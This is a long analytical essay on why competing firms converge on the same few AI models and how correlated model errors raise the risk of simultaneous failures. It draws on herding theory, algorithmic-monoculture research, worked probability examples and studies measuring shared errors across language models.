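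In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's retail business had called its engineers to a meeting after a series of outages, and that the briefing note had mentioned AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them. Outsiders cannot check this without the company's incident records. The timing of the outages is not enough to show whether AI contributed to them, because a company that makes thousands of software changes will have some outages after any new policy.

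Any link between competition and these events is inferred. Amazon sells Kiro in a market with strong rivals, and heavy use by its own engineers helps it improve and promote the product, which is a plausible motive for the memo. But neither the reports nor Amazon's replies show that fear of a competitor led anyone to give the tool excessive permissions.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reversed part of a deployment that had worked well by some measures. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month, doing the work of 700 full-time employees. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered as a result. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could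 always speak to a person. Competition may have made saving money more urgent, but Siemiatkowski's explanation does not show this, because a company with no rivals would also be tempted to cut costs.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more quickly. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an automated voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime to answer them. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts, admitting that it had not considered all the relevant factors when it decided that it did not need the jobs. The bank had misjudged how much work the system would save, but its explanation gives no indication that competition led to the mistake, which a monopoly could also have made.

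These cases became known because journalists or a union took an interest in them. Companies have little reason to publicise an agent that fails quietly, and agents that work get little coverage. A collection of failures therefore cannot show how often early deployment goes wrong. The same limitation applies to Jackson's further examples, which include agents that wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information.

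### What early mistakes could cost

Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI. He draws on Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied disasters in complex technology. Perrow held that some accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and are so tightly linked that there is no time to intervene. Companies are adding AI agents, which act quickly and sometimes unpredictably, to systems that already fit this description. Jackson concludes that countries and firms should judge AI by its net benefit after losses from accidents.

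On this view, the first to adopt may not do best. Suppose one firm gains 10 a year from its agents and loses 4 a year to accidents. A second firm starts two years later with better controls, so it gains the same 10 but loses only 1. The first firm is 12 ahead when the second begins, but the second gains 3 on it every year and catches up after four years. The first firm could still stay ahead if it keeps the customers it gained early or learns from its accidents. Jackson's essay relies on hypothetical scenarios like this one, which show that a careful latecomer could win but not how often that happens.

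Jackson compares AI incidents to fires, which can spread from a careless owner's property to a careful one's. Good controls help a firm prevent its own accidents and recover from those of others. Because the firm itself benefits, it has a selfish reason for caution, whereas both firms in the two-firm game ignored the damage to outsiders. A manager who understood this might wait even while rivals rushed ahead, but only if accidents were costly and frequent enough to affect the firm's accounts before the lost sales did.

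*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks anonymously over several rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. They used a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and assumed that governments and companies took no further measures against the risks. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49, tied for highest with AI systems that have dangerous capabilities. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is a much lower bar.

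Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race among "AI developers or state-like actors" who may release unsafe systems in their hurry. A bank that installs an unreliable loan assistant to keep up with another bank does not clearly fit that definition. The rating is therefore weak evidence about adoption races, relevant mainly because a hurried developer may supply a faulty model to many customers at once. The percentages are averages of personal judgements, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could have moved a risk above or below 10%. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the results. When the panel assumed that governments and companies would take practical precautions, it still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but competitive dynamics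 was not one of them.

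## Why rivals end up on the same few models

An adoption race explains why firms hurry, but a hundred banks in a hurry could in principle each install a different model. Several forces push them towards the same few. Some affect even buyers who ignore their rivals, while others make buyers want what their rivals already have.

### Few models to choose from

Training a foundation model costs the same whether ten customers use it or ten million. Suppose training costs £1 billion and serving each customer costs £1,000. A provider with 100,000 customers covers its costs by charging each £11,000, while a provider with 10,000 customers has to charge £101,000. A bank that trained such a model only for itself would pay the whole £1 billion. A small provider can survive by training a cheaper model, but that model will usually be weaker. Some developers publish models that anyone can download, so users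 don't pay for training. A firm that runs such a model on its own computers also avoids a provider's outages, but its copy makes the same errors as everyone else's.

Small differences in quality can narrow the choice further. Suppose model A misreads 2% of documents, model B misreads 3%, and each error costs £50 to correct. If the prices are equal, a bank that processes 100,000 documents a year saves £50,000 a year by choosing A. Every other bank with similar documents has the same reason to choose A, so a gap of one percentage point could give A the whole market. B keeps some customers only if it is cheaper or does certain tasks better. If B later overtakes A, buyers who can switch easily may all move to B, and they would still be relying on the same model as each other.

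### Models inside bought software

Many firms never choose a model, because they buy finished software from a vendor that has already chosen one. Suppose a hundred banks buy loan software from ten vendors, ten banks to each vendor, and seven of the vendors use the same model. Each vendor has only a tenth of the market, yet seventy banks depend on one model. If one of those seventy switched to another vendor at random to spread its risk, it would have a two-in-three chance of getting the same model.

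British financial firms increasingly buy their AI from outside suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that such suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. In human resources the share was 65%. Respondents listed "embedded or 'hidden' models" among the risks they expected to grow most over the next three years.

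The Bank of England and the FCA published a follow-up survey in October 2026, with 196 respondents. The share of AI systems from outside suppliers had risen to 39%, and to 53% among the systems that matter most to the business, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). While 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, only 24% did for systems they had bought. A bank without that understanding may not know which model its software uses, let alone whether its competitors use the same one.

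Both surveys also measured how much business goes to the largest providers.

| Combined share of the three largest | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | 18% | 44% | 54% |
| Cloud providers | somewhat above 73% | 73% | 79% |

The shares for models have tripled in four years, but the figures are not fully comparable. In 2024 each firm listed its three main outside providers of models, and the 44% is a share of all the names listed. It does not measure how many models firms used or how heavily they used them. Foundation models made up only 17% of AI uses at the time, so many of the listed providers probably supplied older kinds of model. The 54% is a share of firms' relationships with companies that sell online access to a model. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions also changed between the surveys.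 Most of the detailed findings for 2026 come from 105 firms that answered the full survey and do not describe the whole sector.

The largest providers' share of mentions can also understate how many firms depend on one company. Suppose a hundred banks each list three providers, one large provider that they all use and two small ones that no other bank uses. The three largest providers then have only 102 of the 300 mentions, or 34%, although every bank depends on the same company. Models built into purchased software may not appear on the lists.

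Most of the agents in the 2026 survey advise people. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. So a person at most British financial firms has a chance to catch an agent's error before it takes effect, but people at different banks may still accept the same bad recommendation.

### Copying a rival's choice

Testing a model on its own work takes a firm time, but it can learn from a competitor's choice without running any tests. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and a paper by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch from the same year showed how sensible people who learn from one another's choices can all settle on the wrong option.

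Suppose either of two models could be better, and each firm's own trial identifies the better one 70% of the time. Firms choose one after another, and each sees what the earlier firms bought but not their trial results. If the first two firms choose model A, the third can infer that both of their trials favoured A. Even if its own trial favours B, the evidence is two to one for A, so it buys A. The fourth firm learns nothing from the third firm's purchase, because the third would have bought A whatever its trial had shown. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also buys A, as does every firm after it.

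There is a 9% chance that the first two trials are both wrong. If they disagree, they cancel out and the next two firms start afresh. In a long line of buyers, the group settles on the worse model about 16% of the time. A thousand firms that shared their trial results would almost never make that mistake. Copying is less dangerous when buyers publish how well a model works for them, or when a wrong choice soon becomes obvious. If an agent's mistakes are rare or subtle, later buyers have little reason to reconsider.

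### Failing together costs less than failing alone

Managers may also copy their rivals to protect their reputations, a motive Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modelled in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. In their model, some managers are able and others are not, and nobody knows which are which. Able managers tend to receive the same information because it reflects something real, while the others receive random noise. Two managers who make the same choice therefore look more likely to be able. A manager who fails alongside others looks less incompetent than one who fails alone, because the shared failure may have been bad luck. A manager can then do best by copying an earlier decision even when private information points the other way. The argument requires able managers to be wrong about the same things. If they erred independently, an employer who knew how a manager's decision had turned out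 would learn nothing more about that manager's ability from whether a colleague had made the same one.

Blame can lead a firm to choose a less reliable AI model. Suppose every rival uses model A, which fails badly in 10% of years, while model B fails in 8%. Each failure causes the firm a direct loss of 10. Blame adds 2 if its rivals fail at the same time, but 8 if it fails alone. Leaving aside the rare years in which both models fail, the firm loses an average of 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 a year with A and 0.08 × 18 = 1.44 with B. It therefore picks A, although without blame its average loss would be lower with B, at 0.8 against 1.0. If its rivals all used B instead, the firm would choose B too.

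Banks may have an additional reason to make similar investments, since they can foresee that a regulator is more likely to rescue them if they fail together. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too Many to Fail*, observed that a regulator can decline to rescue a single failed bank because a healthy bank can buy it. When many banks fail at once, few healthy ones are left to buy them, so it is better for the regulator to rescue some or all of the failed banks.

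Suppose each of two banks has a 10% chance of failing, and the regulator rescues them only if both fail. A rescue is worth 20 to a failed bank's owners, and a bank that survives alone gains 4 by buying the other cheaply. If the banks' investments are independent, each bank gains an average of 0.09 × 4 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.56. If their investments are identical, the banks always fail together, and each gains an average of 0.10 × 20 = 2. If the banks believed the regulator would never rescue anyone, they would expect to gain 0.36 from independent investments and nothing from identical ones. Acharya and Yorulmazer found that small banks have a stronger incentive to imitate than large ones, which can expect a rescue even if they fail alone.

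An outage at an AI provider is unlikely to bankrupt a bank, so the rescue argument applies to AI only in weaker forms. A regulator might, for example, excuse a late report if every bank's report was late.

Firms have an incentive to match a rival's model when the penalty for failing alone is larger than the reward for staying open while others are down. Customers leaving for a rival would not be enough to create this incentive. Suppose two firms use different but equally reliable models, and business worth 6 moves to the other firm whenever one fails alone. Each firm is as likely to gain the 6 as to lose it, so on average it does no worse than if both used the same model and no business moved. Managers may still face a larger penalty than reward, since they are rarely promoted for avoiding a failure. These theories were developed for investment and bank lending, so applying them to AI purchases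 is an inference.

### When the more accurate algorithm makes both firms worse off

Even managers who care only about good decisions can all choose the same algorithm and regret the result. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiters or with an algorithm from a single vendor. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas recruiters at different firms make independent mistakes. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available.

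A simplified version shows what can go wrong. One of three applicants is worth 100 to whichever firm hires her, and the other two are worth nothing. A firm's recruiters rank her first 60% of the time, and the algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time. When either doesn't rank her first, it is equally likely to rank her second or third. Each firm's average earnings over both hiring orders are as follows.

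| | Firm B uses recruiters | Firm B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A uses recruiters** | A earns 44, B earns 44 | A earns 40.5, B earns 50.5 |
| **Firm A uses the algorithm** | A earns 50.5, B earns 40.5 | A earns 42.5, B earns 42.5 |

A and B each earn more with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both use it and earn 42.5 each. They would have earned 44 each if both had used their recruiters. This is the same trap as in the deployment game, but here the technology costs nothing to use and has no faults beyond those recruiters have.

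The loss comes from the second firm's choice. If both firms use the algorithm, they both miss the excellent applicant whenever it ranks her last, which happens 15% of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm misses her 40% of the time, but the second firm's recruiters then make their own judgement of the remaining two applicants and miss her only 30% of the time, so both firms miss her 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3).

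The trap exists when the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between 67% and 76% of the time. In that range, both firms use it, but both would be better off if neither did. Between 60% and 67%, one firm uses it and the other does better by keeping its recruiters. Above 76%, sharing the algorithm improves the firms' joint result.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each list's first choice is better on average than its second choice. A firm that hires second then does better with a new independent ranking than with the runner-up on the list its rival used. The other condition is that a firm hiring second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because that firm is more likely to have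 left a good applicant behind.

The proof starts from the accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm earns the same with the algorithm as with its own recruiters. In the example, this accuracy is two-thirds, and the firm earns about 41.7 either way. If the rival used recruiters too, the firm would earn more with its own, because the rival would take the best applicant less often. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither used the algorithm. This remains true after a slight improvement that makes the algorithm each firm's best choice.

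Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. They always hold in the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three applicants if each applicant's estimated value is the true value plus an error from a normal or Laplace distribution. With 15 applicants and Laplace errors, the first condition can fail, and a firm may do better by sharing its rival's ranking. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard description, an independent ranking has no advantage, so each firm does best with the most accurate ranking available.

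The losses can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three applicants and normal errors, the shared algorithm lowers the joint result by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four applicants, each firm earns about 0.551 with the algorithm and would have earned 0.552 without it. They can construct much worse cases, including some in which the firms' hires are worth less than they cost. Any firm would find it hard to detect a loss of a few per cent, because nothing breaks and the algorithm is more accurate than the firm's own recruiters.

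### A defence of shared algorithms

Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden later argued in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that critics have exaggerated the dangers of algorithmic monoculture. They first address the fear that a person whom a shared algorithm ranks low will be rejected everywhere. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however firms rank applicants.

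Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, Ann, Ben and Cat, and firm 1 chooses first. There are six ways to rank the three. If the firms share an algorithm, Cat is left out only when she ranks third, which happens in two of the six rankings, or one-third. If they use separate algorithms, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. Cat is left out in the six pairs where firm 1 ranks Ann first (two rankings) and firm 2 ranks Ben above Cat (three rankings). She is also left out in the six pairs where Ann and Ben are swapped. That makes 12 pairs out of 36, which is also one-third.

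This calculation treats every ranking as equally likely, as someone who knew nothing about the algorithms would. If every available algorithm put all the members of one group or another at the bottom, sharing one would certainly exclude a group, while using separate ones might not. The result also depends on the fixed number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing can exclude more people where every judge can pick the same winner, as with film awards. Fraud checks are similar. If every bank's software wrongly flags the same customer, that customer may be unable to open an account anywhere, and no other customer gains a place as a result.

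They take the loss of information more seriously. Separate algorithms that are each as accurate as the shared one give the firms more independent evidence about the applicants. They discuss a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which the chance that only the best applicants get jobs approaches 100% as the number of independent algorithms grows, if very large errors are rare enough. Real algorithms are unlikely to be independent, because they often learn from overlapping data and process the same CVs. The more their errors coincide, the less a firm gains by using a different one.

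A shared system can also stop learning about options it has wrongly rejected. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If the better option starts with a run of bad luck, they may abandon it and never discover their mistake. If people belong to several groups that do not share records, an unlucky start in one group does not affect the others. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to produce the evidence needed to identify the better option. The problem is smaller when a platform deliberately tries uncertain options, as large online platforms do, or when some users ignore its recommendations. Herding among AI buyers could cause a similar loss, because people learn little about a model that nobody buys.

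Hedden and Raghavan propose using an ensemble, a single system that combines the judgements of many. If 25 independent estimates of an applicant's value each have a typical error of 0.5, their average has a typical error of 0.1. In a simulation of hiring from a pool of 1,000 applicants, a shared ensemble selected the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did noticeably worse. The ensemble uses all of the estimates in every decision, whereas firms with separate algorithms each use only their own.

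They doubt that firms could always build such an ensemble. Somebody would have to collect the information that each firm now gathers for itself, such as one firm's personality test and another's interview notes. If the ensemble needed every hiring manager's opinion, it would save little work. Averaging also does not remove errors that all the estimates share.

Competition may limit the damage even without an ensemble, because a firm that finds good applicants whom the shared algorithm overlooks can hire them. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that firms that can freely choose among shared and independent rankings together achieve at least half of the best possible joint result. They say the loss can be much smaller than half outside unusual cases. The incentive to differ is strongest where rivals compete for a prize that only one can have. For example, drug companies with the same AI system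 would not all want to develop the compound it ranks first, because only one of them could patent it.

### Outages and simultaneous actions

This debate is about how well firms select people, measured by the total or average value of those they hire. That measure is the same whether two firms make their mistakes on the same day or a year apart, but the harm from outages depends heavily on their timing. None of the three objections Hedden and Raghavan consider is about outages.

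In the hiring models, two firms cannot hire the same person, so even firms with identical rankings have to act differently. Many other activities lack this safeguard. For example, fifty funds can all sell the same bond at once.

An ensemble improves selection by pooling information, but it can make its users more dependent on whoever runs it. If fifty employers replaced their separate systems with one ensemble, they might all hire better people, but none of them could use it during an outage.

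## How shared errors change the odds, and how often models err together

Suppose ten firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If their failures are independent, at least one firm fails in about 9.6% of years (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and all ten fail in the same year about once in 10²⁰ years. If every failure instead comes from a model they all share, no firm fails in 99% of years and all ten fail in the other 1%. The average number of failures is 0.1 a year in both cases.

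Most industries probably lie in between. Say a fifth of each firm's failures come from the shared model and the rest from the firm's own mistakes, such as giving an agent too many permissions. All ten firms then fail together in about 0.2% of years, or once in 500 years.

| Source of failures | Years with at least one failure | Years in which all ten fail | Average failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
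| All independent | 9.6% | practically none | 0.1 |
| A fifth from the shared model | 7.9% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| All from the shared model | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |

Better controls at each firm do little to prevent joint failures. If every firm halved the failures it causes on its own, each would have 40% fewer bad years, but all ten would still fail together once in 500 years.

A shared fault can also stay hidden for a long time. Ten firms with independent faults have only a 13% chance of going 20 years without a failure, compared with 82% for ten firms that share every fault. A 20-year record without failures is therefore much weaker evidence of safety in an industry where everyone uses the same model.

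### When it is worse to fail together

Customers of a failed firm can often switch to another if one is still open. Suppose a failure costs the public 1 unit when rivals can take over the work and 5 when none can. If each system fails in 1% of years, ten firms with independent faults cost the public about 0.1 units a year, and ten firms that depend entirely on one model cost 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5. Sharing is better only if the shared model fails in fewer than 0.2% of years, which is less than a fifth as often as the separate systems. In general, if failing together makes each failure k times as costly, sharing is better when the shared system fails less than 1/k as often.

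A shortage of repair specialists is one thing that raises k. If a team can repair one firm a day, ten firms that fail in different months are each repaired within a day. If all ten fail at once, they wait five and a half days on average. A fault in the shared model needs only one repair, but each firm may still have to find and correct the wrong decisions in its own records.

In other cases k is close to 1. A customer who gets a wrong invoice gains nothing from other firms' invoices being right. Only the number of errors matters, so the more reliable model is the better choice even if everyone uses it. Failing together can even be an advantage. A carmaker that needs parts from ten suppliers has to stop production when any one of them fails. It would stop in 9.6% of years if their faults were independent, but in only 1% if they shared every fault.

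### What an extra model adds

An organisation may try to protect itself from errors by combining the answers of several models. How much this helps depends on the models' error correlation, usually written ρ (rho). This measures how much more often two models are wrong on the same inputs than their accuracy alone predicts. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide.

Suppose N models estimate the same quantity, such as the value of a house. Their errors average zero, each has variance σ² (the average squared error), and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of the N separate variances, which add up to Nσ², plus ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ways of matching one model with another. The average error is the sum divided by N, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by N²:

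variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. If the errors were independent, the average of n models would have variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the formula above gives the effective number of independent systems:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten systems are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.1, to 1.8 if it is 0.5, and to 1.1 if it is 0.9. The equivalent number of independent systems, n, never exceeds 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand systems are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

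Correlated errors also make agreement between models weaker evidence that an answer is right. *Scaling Sameness* (2026), an article by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, warns that people who monitor a group of agents can mistake a shared failure for confirmation. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong 1.2% of the time. If their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, it is wrong 6% of the time, about five times as often.

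The effective number measures how much an average improves, not the chance that every system fails. When a fifth of the ten firms' failures come from the shared model, the correlation between any two firms is about 0.2, and all ten fail together once in 500 years. The correlation would also be about 0.2 if a shared fault occurred in 0.8% of years and each firm had a 50% chance of suffering from it, with each firm still failing in 1% of years overall. But all ten would then fail together only about once in 120,000 years. Assessing the worst case therefore requires knowing how widely a shared fault spreads, which the average correlation between pairs does not show.

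### Early evidence of joint failures

Researchers were measuring joint failures before language models came into wide commercial use. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) divides the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems' errors were independent. For example, if three employers' systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, independent errors would lead all three to wrongly reject 0.1% of applicants. If the actual figure is 2%, the ratio is 20.

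The first experiments tested systems that shared training data, using three datasets common in fairness research. Sharing data reliably made joint failures more common. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing groups' average results could miss much of it.

The results for shared foundation models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues adapted CLIP, an image model, and RoBERTa, a text model, to several tasks. They found more joint failures when they left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer for each task than when they adjusted the whole model each time. How customers adapt a model can therefore matter as much as whether they share it. Many firms now leave the provider's model unchanged and send it their own instructions. The experiments did not include this approach, but it resembles training only a final layer more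 than adjusting the whole model.

*When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes a follow-up study of commercial products. The researchers used 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022, covering nine models for text, images and speech from companies such as Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. In every set of competing products, all the models were right together or wrong together more often than would be expected from their accuracy.

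When one product improved, it mostly helped people for whom competing products already worked. Suppose three speech recognisers each fail for 10% of speakers, and all three fail for the same 4%. One of them could cut its failure rate to 7% by improving only for speakers the other two already serve, and the same 4% would still have no product that worked for them.

The researchers also compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin conditions. The models succeeded or failed together more often than expected on darker skin and slightly less often than expected on light skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference. Gaps in the models' training images could explain this, but the researchers had no information about commercial models' training data. They also did not know who was using the products, so they could not tell how many people the shared errors had harmed.

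### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 language models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the other, HELM, run by Stanford. Both publish models' answers to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

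| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random guessing would predict. The 60% figure covers only the questions that both models got wrong. If two models both miss the same 10% of questions and agree on 60% of those, they give the same wrong answer to 6% of all questions.

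Random guessing is also a low baseline. A good examiner writes wrong answers that look right, so people who have never met may choose the same one. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports an extreme case from the Hugging Face type of question, in which 37 models all missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and sometimes all picked the same wrong option. The answer key may be wrong for some of those questions, in which case the models agreed because they were right.

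A few pairs of models on HELM were nearly identical. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A firm that bought one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement on errors. On HELM, having the same provider added 2.2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models did. On Hugging Face, having the same provider added 6.6 points and having the same basic design added 7.6, while the same difference in accuracy added 5. Buying from a second provider therefore seems to remove some shared errors, but far from all of them.

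### Whether better models err more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the link with accuracy using a more refined measure. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy, and divide by the largest excess that is possible:

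similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each gives the right answer a probability of 70% on average. Independent models would both pick the right answer 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If each spread the remaining 30% evenly over the three wrong options, they would pick the same wrong one 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), so they would agree by chance 52% of the time. If the models actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A similarity of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

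An older measure treated two models as agreeing whenever both were wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues count different wrong answers as disagreement. They also use the probabilities that each model assigns to all the options. So a model that is 51% sure of an answer and another that is 49% sure of it count as nearly the same, although their first choices differ.

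They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A different basic design did not seem to be enough to prevent similar mistakes.

Some later results do not fit this pattern. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini, the best-performing pair, had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks. The errors of eight weaker models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.90. With so few tasks, a handful of unusual ones could affect the figures, but the link between accuracy and similarity evidently does not hold for every pair of models and every kind of work.

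Models' writing has become more uniform in some ways over time and less uniform in others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared models released between 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures. Newer models repeated themselves more. Their answers differed more from one another in wording and detail but were more similar in overall meaning. Differences in wording would not help much if the models made the same factual mistake.

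### Hard questions and shared weaknesses

Two models can appear to share a weakness simply because some questions are harder for every model. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and any model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right, or 70% overall. If their errors are otherwise independent, two models will be both right or both wrong on 70.5% of the questions. A calculation that ignores difficulty would predict only 58% for independent models, and would therefore give these two an error correlation of about 0.3.

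In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) applied this objection to the measures used by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues. Garg also co-wrote Kim's study. Jo and colleagues used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement on both leaderboards fell sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

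But the method estimates a question's difficulty from the number of models that miss it. If all the models miss the same questions because they share a weakness, the method classifies those questions as hard and detects nothing unusual. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models on HELM. The models seemed unrelated when analysed alone, and the correlation between them appeared only as the researchers added models from other companies. The researchers also proved that a flexible enough definition of chance can account for any amount of agreement.

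Jo and colleagues concluded that HELM's data cannot settle whether its models share weaknesses. On Hugging Face, which has a more varied collection of models, they found two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to any subject the models might specialise in. They take this as evidence of some real monoculture there.

For two banks that use different models, this dispute affects the remedy more than the size of the risk. If a certain type of contract is hard for every model, both banks will misread such contracts and changing models will not help, so they would do better to send those contracts to a lawyer. If the errors instead come from the two models' common background, a model with a different background could catch them.

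*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used people's answers to avoid the circular definition of difficulty. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, so Kohli took the majority's label as correct and treated disagreement among the people as a sign of difficulty.

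The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent models (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case per 1,000 pairs. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of that shortfall, or 13.5% on a finer difficulty scale.

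However, human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what is hard for a model. Kohli's models often labelled sentence pairs as contradictions when most people saw none, and this accounted for about half of the errors that all nine made. Some pairs may also have several reasonable readings, so part of the shared "error" could be consistent disagreement with most people. The result is unlikely to come from one unusual test, because it held on three sets of sentences and a different kind of task.

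### Results for current models

Kohli's models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which providers have since replaced. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) tested how well six of the most capable models chose the better of two AI-written answers. The average correlation of their errors was 0.44, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between models from different providers (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

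When a leading model was paired with a weaker open-weight model, which anyone can download, their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding weaker models therefore made the answers more independent, but it did not always make the majority vote more accurate, because weaker models also make more mistakes. Adjusting for which questions the open-weight models tended to get wrong barely changed the correlation among the leading models. But because the two groups make such different mistakes, the weaker models' errors may be a poor measure of which questions are hard for the stronger ones.

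Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they corrected for tempting wrong answers by checking how the other 36 models answered. If most models that miss a question choose option C, two models that both choose C are counted as only slightly more similar. After this correction, agreement on wrong answers was still above chance on average. The correction does not adjust for some questions being harder than others, so shared difficulty may explain part of the excess.

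They also tried to use the way models write to predict which pairs would fail together. A file-compression program can store two texts in less space if the texts share patterns, so the researchers compressed pairs of answers to open-ended requests and measured the space saved, after allowing for how often each character occurred. Excess agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 (the maximum is 1) among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among the least similar. Similarity of meaning made no comparable difference. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict, so this method could help a buyer choose a backup model but could not guarantee that its errors would be independent.

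Models also share errors when they have no list of answers to choose from. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to make rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 such estimates were worth 1.65 independent ones. Asking the same model again does not remove its consistent tendency to guess too high or too low, so the correlation rose to 0.91 and 30 estimates were worth only 1.1. Errors were not detectably more similar between models from the same family than between models from different families.

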